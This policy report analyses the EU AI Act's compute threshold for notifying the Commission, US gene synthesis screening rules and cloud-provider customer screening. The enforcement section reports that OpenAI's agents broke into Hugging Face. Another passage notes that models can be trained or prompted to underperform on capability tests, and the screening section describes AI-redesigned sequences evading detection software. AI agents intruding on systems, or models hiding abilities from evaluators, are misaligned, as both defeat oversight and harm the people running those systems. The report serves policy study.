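| 5 October 2026 | The company signs a contract for 20,000 chips from March |
| 18 January 2027 | It settles on the size of the model and the amount of data |
| 1 March | It finishes its small-scale experiments, fixes the plan and commits the chips |
| 8 March | Pre-training starts |
| 15 March | Notice is due, if the two weeks run from 1 March |
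| 19 March | The cumulative total passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 29 April | Pre-training ends |

It is not settled when the company "knew". In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) list six moments at which a developer's knowledge improves, from planning the hardware three to twelve months ahead to the end of training. They prefer the fourth, when the developer commits its resources to a final plan. By then it has a confident estimate of the compute but has not yet spent most of the money. Different parts of the study put this moment between a few days and four weeks before training. For the company in Lyon, it is 1 March.

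This seems too late for a run of this size. The company only needs to know that the run will exceed 10^25 operations, which it can know long before it has an exact total. On 18 January its pre-training estimate was already 3.6 times the threshold. Even in October it could have calculated that the rented chips, at 40% of their peak speed, would perform 10^25 operations in 15 days. The test in the guidelines is whether crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely", so the Commission could well argue that notice was due by 1 February, five weeks before training. The later moment makes more sense for a developer planning a run of about 1.1 × 10^25, where a small change of plan would determine whether the run crosses the threshold.

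The difference is not serious for the Lyon company. Notice on 15 March still reaches the Commission 45 days before pre-training ends. If the company wrongly waited until it had crossed the threshold, its notice could arrive as late as 2 April, 27 days before the end. But a cluster like SpaceX's Colossus 2, at the speed estimated earlier, could do as much computation as the whole project in about 14 hours. A developer with such a cluster could decide on a run, finish it and still notify the Commission within two weeks.

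Erben and colleagues also recommend three reports: a first notice when the developer allocates the compute, a fuller one after training, and another once the model is final. The first would include the number and type of chips, their expected efficiency and the planned duration. The Commission asks for much less, and a single figure with an explanation gives officials little help in deciding which models to examine first.

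### Contesting the presumption

When it notifies the Commission, the Lyon company can argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. It must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can submit forecasts of the model's test scores and details of its design and data. It can't argue that safeguards will make a powerful model harmless, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing risk, not as evidence that there is none. Before refusing, the Commission must show the company a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end, but the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

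The company might have a good case. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the guidelines confirm that this level will rise over time. Grok 4 used about eleven times as much compute as the Lyon model will. But the threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it, so as the leading models improve, more developers will cross it with models far behind the leading ones. Each can ask for a reasoned decision.

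### What the Commission can demand

A developer in the special class must evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, considers the theft of a model's weights a serious incident even if no one is hurt. California's rule covers such a theft only if it results in death or injury.

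The Commission can request information, evaluate the model itself, order the developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. None of these powers requires a developer to get permission to train. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can place the model in the special class on its own initiative and fine the developer. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to models that deserve attention, including ones trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

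### Modified models

A developer's later work on its own model, however extensive, counts as part of the same model. If the Lyon company doubled the model's training compute after release, it would have to update its documentation and keep assessing the risks, but it probably would not have to notify the Commission again.

A different company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the result only if the change is significant. The European Commission generally considers a change significant if it uses more than a third of the compute used for the original. For the Lyon model, that is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a company that used more to retrain it would have to send its own notice. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff for a model with systemic risk is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies that modify large models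 therefore have a reason to ask the original developer how much compute it used.

The rule has a gap because two companies could modify the model one after the other, each using 30% of the original compute, and neither would have to notify the Commission. The Commission currently expects few modifications to reach a third of that amount, and says its approach may change.

### Checking the notices

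A developer can break the rules by reporting too low a figure or by reporting nothing. To catch low figures, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring developers to estimate compute with both the architecture-based and the hardware-based method, and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. That threshold is far too generous, because the Lyon company could understate its compute fivefold without triggering the presumption of a breach. The two methods normally agree within a factor of two, so officials could reasonably start asking questions when the estimates differ by a factor of three.

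Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a company that falsifies both sets of figures consistently would still pass the check. Cloud providers could supply independent figures, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission would need cooperation from other governments or a way to enforce EU law abroad. The study therefore raises the possibility of a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud providers to confirm their usage.

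The study proposes finding undeclared runs by identifying the largest customers of cloud companies, keeping a map of large clusters, looking for models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute, and protecting whistleblowers. It concludes that comprehensive checking is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements. But the Commission has an advantage over a regulator trying to find every run in the world, because it is interested in models on the European market, and a developer can't easily sell a model to Europeans in secret. Officials can test such a model and ask how the company trained it.

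### The position in December 2026

This year the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the 10^25 threshold and the two-week deadline.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear how many models the Commission has been notified of. The number could be well below the total that exist, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act. This deadline may apply to all 33 models on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, since the list stops in mid-2025.

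On 24 August, three weeks after the Commission received its new powers, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and the requests as a sign that the Office now expects developers to be ready.

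In July, before the system was fully in force, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai.

A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters on 11 September that AI companies should get their models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. By late November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had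 changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which campaign groups and researchers asked EU leaders to follow such requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. This suggests that the Commission had not yet gone beyond questions. The signatories also complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute.

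That capacity is small. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, discuss analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against the leading developers is politically fragile. They also found that none of the other nineteen jurisdictions they studied, which exclude the United States and China, legally requires developers to evaluate their models. None of them is therefore an obvious substitute if the Commission backs down.

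### Is compute the right trigger?

The alternatives to compute also have problems. Test scores require a trained model, which a developer can train or prompt to do badly, and the tests cover only some abilities. The cost of training is available in advance, but companies could argue over whether to include salaries and failed experiments, and the same money buys about 1.35 times as much computation each year as the year before. Compute is easier to define, and both the company and an outsider with the right records can estimate it by the methods described earlier.

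Compute is also related to what a model can do. Researchers have found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers use more parameters, data and compute, and that these errors help predict performance on other tasks. Because compute is expensive, a threshold does not apply to small companies. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million.

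However, a model's ability is only loosely related to the computation used to train it. In a 2024 critique, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 had a clear scientific basis. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Erben and colleagues, responding to Hooker, accept this and cite the V3 and R1 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They argue that the threshold should identify the most advanced models, while the Commission deals individually with dangerous ones below it. This is reasonable as long as officials hear about the models below the threshold, but the developers of those models have no duty to notify the Commission.

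Distillation makes the problem worse. A company could train a large model for internal use and then train a smaller one, with 50 billion parameters, to imitate it. Training the smaller model on 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The company must add to this total the computation used to generate private training data with the large model, but not the far larger amount used to train the large model itself. The company could then release the smaller model to European customers without notifying the Commission, even though it has much of the ability of a larger model that the Commission doesn't know about.

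The threshold captures only some of the growing use of computation after pre-training. Large-scale post-training counts towards the total, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by moving work from pre-training to post-training. The difficult cases are post-training that greatly improves a model with little compute, and a model that becomes more capable because it reasons for longer when answering. Inference for users does not count towards the total. Erben and colleagues consider it outside the scope of a threshold for developers because it happens after development ends. But the developer is often the company running the model, and it may know well how much the model improves when it reasons for longer.

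### How many models will cross the threshold

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that about 30 publicly available models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by April 2025. They forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028 (90% interval), with a median of 165.

They began with the total compute used for AI, which had grown 6.3-fold a year in the historical data. Another analyst's model of chip supply gave 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which produced growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They assumed that the largest run each year used between 5% and 50% of this training compute. To divide the rest, they used the pattern in 296 models from 2017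 to 2023, in which most of the compute went to the biggest models. In 2023, 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They then drew models at random within each size range until they had used up the available compute, and counted those above the threshold.

The count rises under this method for two reasons. First, models that are ten times larger receive roughly ten times as much compute in total, so each tenfold range of sizes contains about the same number of new models every year, around 15. Second, the largest run grows about fourfold a year, which adds another 0.6 of a tenfold range above the fixed threshold. Each year should therefore bring about nine more new models above the threshold than the year before.

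The assumed 40% share for released models looks high, given that final training runs were the smaller part of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Halving the share would roughly halve the estimated sizes but remove only about five models a year. The count could be too low because the data covers only notable models and the forecast leaves out models that other companies have modified. It could also be too high, because not all of the models will be on the EU market and some may not count as general-purpose.

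If the number of models grew at a steady rate from 30 in April 2025 to the median of 165, it would be a little over 60 now. Epoch AI's count of 33 models in mid-2025 fits the start of that path but can't confirm the rest. Erben and colleagues projected between 25 and 2,007 models for August 2025 to August 2026, a range too wide to be much help in deciding how many people to hire.

### Other thresholds and other triggers

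Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation by the Parliament. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that officials can concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced models. This would exempt the Lyon company and any new model the size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The relief would be temporary, because Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, probably more than the number above 10^25 today.

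A threshold that moved with the largest run would keep the workload steadier. Kumar and Manning expect that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year up to 2028. It would also suit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is relative too. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, just above the Lyon model. But if SpaceX disclosed a run of 7 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 7 × 10^26 and Grok 4 would fall below it. Developers would find it hard to plan, and a leading company could affect its rivals' duties by choosing when to reveal a run. A more basic objection is that a model does not become safer because someone has built a bigger one. If a model at 5 × 10^25 can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after the threshold rises above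 it.

Capability is a better basis than training compute for deciding which models need close supervision, and the Commission can already classify a model as posing systemic risk because of what it can do. A broad set of tests would make it harder for a developer to hide an ability by training the model to score poorly on one of them. But these tests come too late to replace advance notice.

The duty could instead apply to the company. Any developer that used more than a certain amount of computing power in a year, or spent more than a certain sum on AI research, would report on all its large models. California does part of this by placing extra duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. A company-level trigger would deal with distillation and with models for internal use, and nobody would need to decide where one model ends and the next begins. Revenue is a poor measure because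 a new company can raise billions and train a leading model before it sells anything. Annual computing power would be better, though regulators would need rules for subsidiaries and joint projects.

The main argument for raising the threshold is that there are too few people to evaluate models. This is a weak reason to require notices for fewer models, even if it is a reason to evaluate fewer, since the Lyon company's notice consists of one number and an explanation. Under the Act, the same 10^25 threshold triggers the notice and puts the model in the special class. If legislators separated the notice from the classification, the Commission could keep the low threshold for notices and choose which models to supervise closely based on what they can do.

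## Screening of gene synthesis orders

The American and European rules on training runs make AI developers report on their own work. In gene synthesis, the sellers check the buyers, and some have done so for about two decades. A customer uploads a sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies. Some laboratories also own a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on the spot.

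A few of the DNA sequences that customers could order belong to dangerous pathogens. In 2002, researchers built poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the cost of the genetic material at $300,000 then and less than $1,000 now. Its authors know the field well but are not neutral, since they work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work on DNA security and has backed a company developing screening technology.

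They and their research partners compared more than 200 points at which someone might stop a biological attack, including the sale of pipettes and biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it. A DNA order also shows who the customer is and what they want, whereas a pipette order doesn't show what the pipettes are for. Only about 200 companies in the world sell gene-length DNA, because it is difficult to make accurately.

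Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the checkpoint is so complete, because people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. The IFP essay itself ranks controlling live pathogens as comparably important, since modifying a virus is far easier than building one.

No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon. The case for screening therefore rests on what people may soon be able to do, and AI has made governments more worried about that. In a trial that Sentinel Bio helped to fund, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory. Access to mid-2025 language models did not substantially help them with the full set of tasks needed to synthesise a virus, although those with access did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. The IFP paper predicts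 that later models will give more help.

### How a company handles an order

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene of 1,500 nucleotides, the letters of a genetic sequence. The synthesis company's software checks the order for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. It moves a window along the order one nucleotide at a time and compares each stretch with a database. The 2024 US framework used a window of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, so this order would require 1,301 overlapping comparisons.

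A match almost never happens by chance, because even a stretch of 50 nucleotides has about 10^30 possible sequences. False alarms happen because related organisms share genes, so a harmless bacterium may share much of its DNA with a dangerous relative. For this reason, the 2024 framework did not count a sequence as one of concern if it also occurred in an unregulated organism or toxin.

Company staff also check the customer's publications and employer, and whether the customer appears on sanctions lists. The customer may not be the user, so ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the preparedness arm of the US health department, recommends verifying every recipient of a sequence of concern and recording each transfer.

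If the software finds a match, an expert at the company decides whether it is real and, if so, whether the customer has a good reason to want the sequence. The expert may ask what the project is and whether the safety committee at the customer's university has approved it. Many customers do have a good reason. For example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention built a synthetic version of the Ebola virus to test treatments more quickly, and a ban on all dangerous sequences would have stopped that work.

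The company then delivers the order or refuses it. A refused customer can try another seller, so reporting the order to the authorities is at least as important as refusing it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), advising companies on the 2024 framework, directed them to report to the FBI's hotline. It directed them to report suspected breaches of export controls to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also surveyed AI developers in 2024.

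Finally, the company saves the order, the screening result and its exchanges with the customer. The 2024 framework asked companies to keep these records for at least three years. If a synthetic pathogen appeared, investigators could use the records to look for whoever bought the parts. They could also search old orders if scientists discovered that a sequence was more dangerous than previously thought.

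### From voluntary practice to federal policy

Companies began screening orders before any government asked them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first screening software to private groups in the mid-2000s, after the poliovirus experiment. Sellers formed consortia to share the software. The best known is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members include companies in the United States, Europe and China.

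The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) followed with its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), which was voluntary and dealt mainly with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins under the strictest federal control. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), also voluntary, extended the advice to everyone who handles the material, including customers.

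Biden's executive order of October 2023, which also required reports of training runs, made the advice a condition of funding. The White House science office (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. Researchers with federal life-sciences grants were to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders. But the companies certified their own compliance, and according to IFP, later tests found that some screened poorly.

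ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that President Trump ordered agencies in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework. The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

### What NSTM-6 requires

Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers, from an "Adherent Supplier". CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that the health department, together with the Department of Agriculture, will keep a public list of these suppliers.

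To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that NIST, the federal standards institute, has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The cutoff of 50 is down from the 200-nucleotide window, a change the 2024 framework was already due to make in October 2026.

According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. Because both will report, it will be harder for a supplier to keep quiet about a valued customer, but the FBI may also receive many reports about legitimate vaccine research. NIST still has to write the timelines and procedures, and how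 well the reporting works will depend largely on whether NIST can separate urgent reports from routine ones.

NIST will set the standards for screening, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them, and test both screeners and suppliers with realistic orders. Under the previous framework, each company largely decided for itself what counted as good screening.

Benchtop synthesisers present a different problem because no seller reviews each order after the machine is sold. The new policy requires the machine itself to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. A laboratory may use it offline only in limited cases and under conditions that NIST has verified. Gronvall objects that the rule covers only new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but does not require them to. IFP considers the number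 in use today small, which makes this the cheapest time to deal with them, but it could not find anyone working full-time on the problem.

The penalties fall mainly on the buyers. A funding recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Because compliance affects federal payments, a university that falsely certified its purchases could also be sued under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy. A supplier that fails NIST's tests could lose its place on the list and the business of every federally funded laboratory.

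The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, reaching full force on about 11 October 2027. NIST has to finish its standards well before then, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but told *Science* that NIST had a lot to do in a short time without knowing whether the money would come. A separate bill would provide $5 million a year to support NIST's work on standards. BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025) lists the bill as having passed from the House to the Senate in July 2026.

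### Private buyers and the two bills

NSTM-6 does not apply to a privately funded company, a private laboratory or an individual working at home. A supplier with both covered and exempt customers may screen everyone because that is easier than running two systems, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. This gap is odd in a policy against terrorism, because the people most likely to misuse DNA probably don't have federal grants, while university scientists who do have them already answer to an employer and a safety committee and have careers to lose.

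Congress could close the gap by regulating the sellers, as Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have proposed in S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Cotton introduced the bill on 29 January, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write rules for every company that makes and sells synthetic DNA to people in the United States, or that sells them synthesisers, regardless of who pays.

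| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Federally funded life-sciences researchers | Federally funded life-sciences researchers | All companies selling to buyers in the United States |
| Length screened | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides | Left to the Commerce Department |
| Proof of screening | The supplier's own statement | Verification and testing by NIST | Audits and test orders at random intervals |
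| Records | 3 years | 8 years | No period given |
| Penalty | Tied to funding | Loss of funding, up to 5 years' ineligibility | Damages of up to $750,000 |

The bill would also address orders split among several companies. Each company sees only its own orders, so none of them may notice anything alarming. The bill would require companies to be able to send information about possible sequences of concern to a shared system, run by the department or an independent body, in a form that protects customers' privacy. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who has long campaigned for better screening, thinks NSTM-6 leaves this weakness in place. Work on an industry clearing house has started, but the IFP paper describes it as early.

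Companies could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and skip customer checks for products that are clearly harmless. The department would have to update the rules at least every two years. A company that failed an audit would get a grace period to fix the problems before it faced damages, which would be capped at $500,000 for an individual.

The Senate bill is weaker than NSTM-6 in two respects. It does not expressly require companies to report suspicious customers to the police or to keep records for a fixed time, though the department might include both in its rules. It also covers only sales to buyers in the United States, so an American company could sell abroad without screening. NTI wants a law that covers foreign customers and companies that resell DNA.

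The House bill, H.R. 10197, may reach further. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, gives its purpose as improving the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". A rule on commerce would not depend on who funds the buyer, and the words "foreign commerce" suggest that the bill could cover exports. Its sponsors introduced it on 31 August, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. NTI finds strengths in both bills and wants the sponsors to merge them. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their legislation in the next one, which NTI hopes will pass a law.

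Support for a law is unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026) called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. Its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter.

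The manufacturers also have a commercial reason to support a mandate. Those that screen pay for it, and competitors that don't can undercut them. A mandate would end that disadvantage, but established companies might also shape the rules so that small rivals cannot afford to comply. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists such regulatory capture among the risks of a mandate. *Competitive Compliance* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) draws on interviews with synthesis companies to argue that uniform standards would prevent it. Whether they would probably depends on the cost of compliance. A small company could easily meet a uniform standard if the screening tools were free, but would struggle if checking each customer took an hour of a biologist's time.

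### How well companies screen

The best-known test involved the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Esvelt and two colleagues at MIT ordered fragments related to the virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. A reviewer could have noticed a match and decided that the customer was legitimate, but it is hard to believe that this happened at all 36 companies. A company also sent a short fragment of the Ebola genome to the IFP authors' shared office without asking any questions.

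Researchers have argued fiercely about the methods used in published tests. The IFP paper says that several unpublished studies, carried out with industry and government, support the general conclusion that screening is inadequate. Its authors worked on one of these studies and reviewed evidence from two more, from 2023 and 2024. The studies are secret to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible, but outsiders therefore have to take the conclusion on trust from people who are campaigning for a mandate.

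A 2025 study in *Science*, led by Microsoft researchers, tested the screening software. The team used AI design tools to alter proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the software, which did not detect them reliably. After developers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the altered sequences that the team judged most likely to work. In laboratory experiments, similar changes to a few harmless proteins often spoiled their function, so many of the sequences that escaped detection might have been useless.

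The IFP paper concludes that AI-designed sequences are a less urgent problem than companies that do not screen at all. That order of priorities was reasonable in June, but the two problems are becoming closer in urgency. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a November update for Sentinel Bio, says that many current screening methods may be inadequate without further fixes, because AI agents have become more capable.

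Better detection usually brings more false alarms, which matter because dangerous orders are so rare. Suppose one order in a million is malicious and the software wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers would examine about 10,000 harmless orders for every malicious one. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would still leave 1,000. A reviewer who sees no real threat for years may well start to approve everything. Checking shorter stretches of DNA makes false alarms harder to avoid, because a short stretch contains less information about where it came from. SecureDNA, a free screening tool, can check sequences as short as 30 nucleotides with few false alarms, according to IFP.

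Companies have also lacked an agreed definition of what to flag. For nearly two decades they asked governments for a detailed list of dangerous sequences, but no government produced one. A voluntary group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk since 2024. NIST could adopt much of that work when it writes the list that NSTM-6 requires.

### What screening costs

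Checking the sequence is cheap, since free software can process thousands of letters a second. Most of the cost of screening comes from checking the customer. A study cited by IFP put the cost per customer at $14.04 for a human reviewer and $1.18 for a reviewer assisted by AI, with equal or better accuracy. The cost fell to about 20 cents where AI could gather the information without human help.

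A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. For a new customer placing a single order, the human check would add 7% to 20% to the price, and the AI-assisted check would add less than 2%. Checking regular customers costs less per order because the company doesn't have to repeat the whole process each time. A shared credential, which a researcher could earn once and show to every seller, would save more.

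A British analysis of mandatory screening, which IFP attributes to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, estimated that each £1 spent would prevent £3.50 of harm, with a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. These figures imply annual costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million.

The costs are much easier to estimate than the benefits, which depend on how likely an engineered pandemic is and how far screening would reduce that chance. Analysts have no past cases from which to estimate either. At the estimated ratio of benefits to costs, screening would still just about pay for itself if the analysts had overestimated the benefits threefold, but not if they had overestimated them tenfold. They could also have underestimated the benefits, because an engineered pandemic could do far more damage than most cost-benefit studies are designed to handle.

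### Would 80% of companies be enough?

The IFP paper argues that screening can work without covering every company, in response to the common objection to any screening scheme that an attacker needs only one careless seller. Its targets are for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% of companies to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests.

They base the target on a model built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. In the model, an attacker may give up or be arrested before ordering anything. Otherwise the attacker chooses a company and gets the material if the company does not screen or screens badly. If the company catches the order, it may report the attacker. An attacker who is neither arrested nor discouraged tries again. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% brought almost no benefit in the model, but the benefit grew quickly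 once coverage passed 50% or 60%.

A simplified version shows where the result comes from. Let c be the share of companies that screen, e the chance that a screening company catches the order, and q the chance that a refusal ends the whole attempt, through arrest or discouragement. If the attacker picks companies at random and keeps trying, then:

chance of success = (1 − c × e) ÷ (1 − c × e × (1 − q))

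With e at 90%, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is:

| Companies that screen | A refusal ends 10% of attempts | Ends 50% | Ends 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 92% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 53% | 18% | 11% |

At 80% coverage, the attacker succeeds four times in five if refusals rarely have consequences, and less than one time in three if they usually do. What happens after a refusal therefore matters as much as how many companies screen. Raising coverage above 80% also helps. In the middle column, covering the last fifth of companies cuts the attacker's chance of success from 44% to 18%. The IFP authors accept that nothing special happens at 80%, and describe it as a target rather than a threshold.

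The first assumption about deterrence is that an attacker cannot tell which companies screen. If the attacker can identify one that doesn't, the chance of success in this simplified version is 100%, whatever the coverage. Monrad and colleagues therefore warn against publishing the names of companies that screen, even though a list would help those companies commercially. NSTM-6 nevertheless has a public list of Adherent Suppliers, because federally funded researchers have to know which companies they may buy from. A company missing from the list is not necessarily careless, since it may have no federally funded customers. But as more of the companies that screen join the list, those that don't become easier to identify. Monrad and colleagues welcomed the policy as a big step towards their goals without mentioning this conflict. A law covering all sellers would largely remove the conflict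 within the United States, because an attacker would have to assume that any company there might screen.

The second assumption is that getting caught has consequences. The IFP paper supports it with the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a professional thief steals many cars and will sooner or later take one with a transmitter, whereas someone planning a biological attack may need to succeed only once. The LoJack result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own model, in which screening at 20% coverage has almost no benefit.

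Deterrence also depends on the person. The risk of a call from the FBI might well deter a researcher with a grudge and a career to protect, but it might not deter a member of a group that expects to die in the attack. An arrest would still stop the group's plot. Either way, someone has to read the reports and act on them quickly. Monrad and colleagues say they are still looking to develop ways of passing signs of misuse to the police, which suggests that the probability q in the formula is currently low.

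The 80% target is also hard to reach without China. By IFP's count, 33% of the companies selling gene-length DNA are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. If all three required screening and every company there complied, coverage would be 69%, and about a third of the companies elsewhere would still have to screen to reach the target. If no Chinese companies screened, coverage could not exceed 67%. Some leading Chinese companies already screen, so the actual limit is higher, but an American law alone cannot bring coverage near 80%.

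American purchasing rules have some effect abroad. IFP spoke to a German company that had bought better screening software because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US research grants. Hopkins likewise expects access to the American market to spread screening without a treaty. This gives foreign companies with American customers a reason to screen, but not those that sell only at home.

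These percentages all cover companies that sell whole genes. Up to five times as many companies sell short pieces of DNA, so 80% of that market could mean about 800 companies. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November that new methods of assembling short pieces have made gene-length screening insufficient by itself. They are working on screening for shorter sequences and on controls for benchtop machines. They say they would give lower priority to measures they have long championed if the technology made those measures outdated.

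## Cloud providers as screeners of their customers

Cloud providers could screen their customers much as DNA synthesis companies do. A provider would identify its largest customers, record how much computing power they use, and tell the government when one of them runs a very large job. Its report would give officials a second account of a run the developer had declared, and could alert them to a developer they had never heard of. Heim and colleagues set out the proposal in detail in March 2024, using the duties of banks as one of their main models.

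### What banks do, and why they report too much

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, whoever the customer is. They must also carry out know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, who controls it and why it wants the account. If a transaction looks like money laundering or another crime, the bank must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and is forbidden to tell the customer.

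FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and about 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions in the 2023 fiscal year. Their usefulness is much harder to measure. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed a group of them and found that law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of their suspicious activity reports. The banks wanted lighter duties, so a low figure helped their case. The figure also leaves out cases in which an investigator finds an old report in FinCEN's database and never contacts the bank. Even so, it suggests that most reports don't help an investigation.

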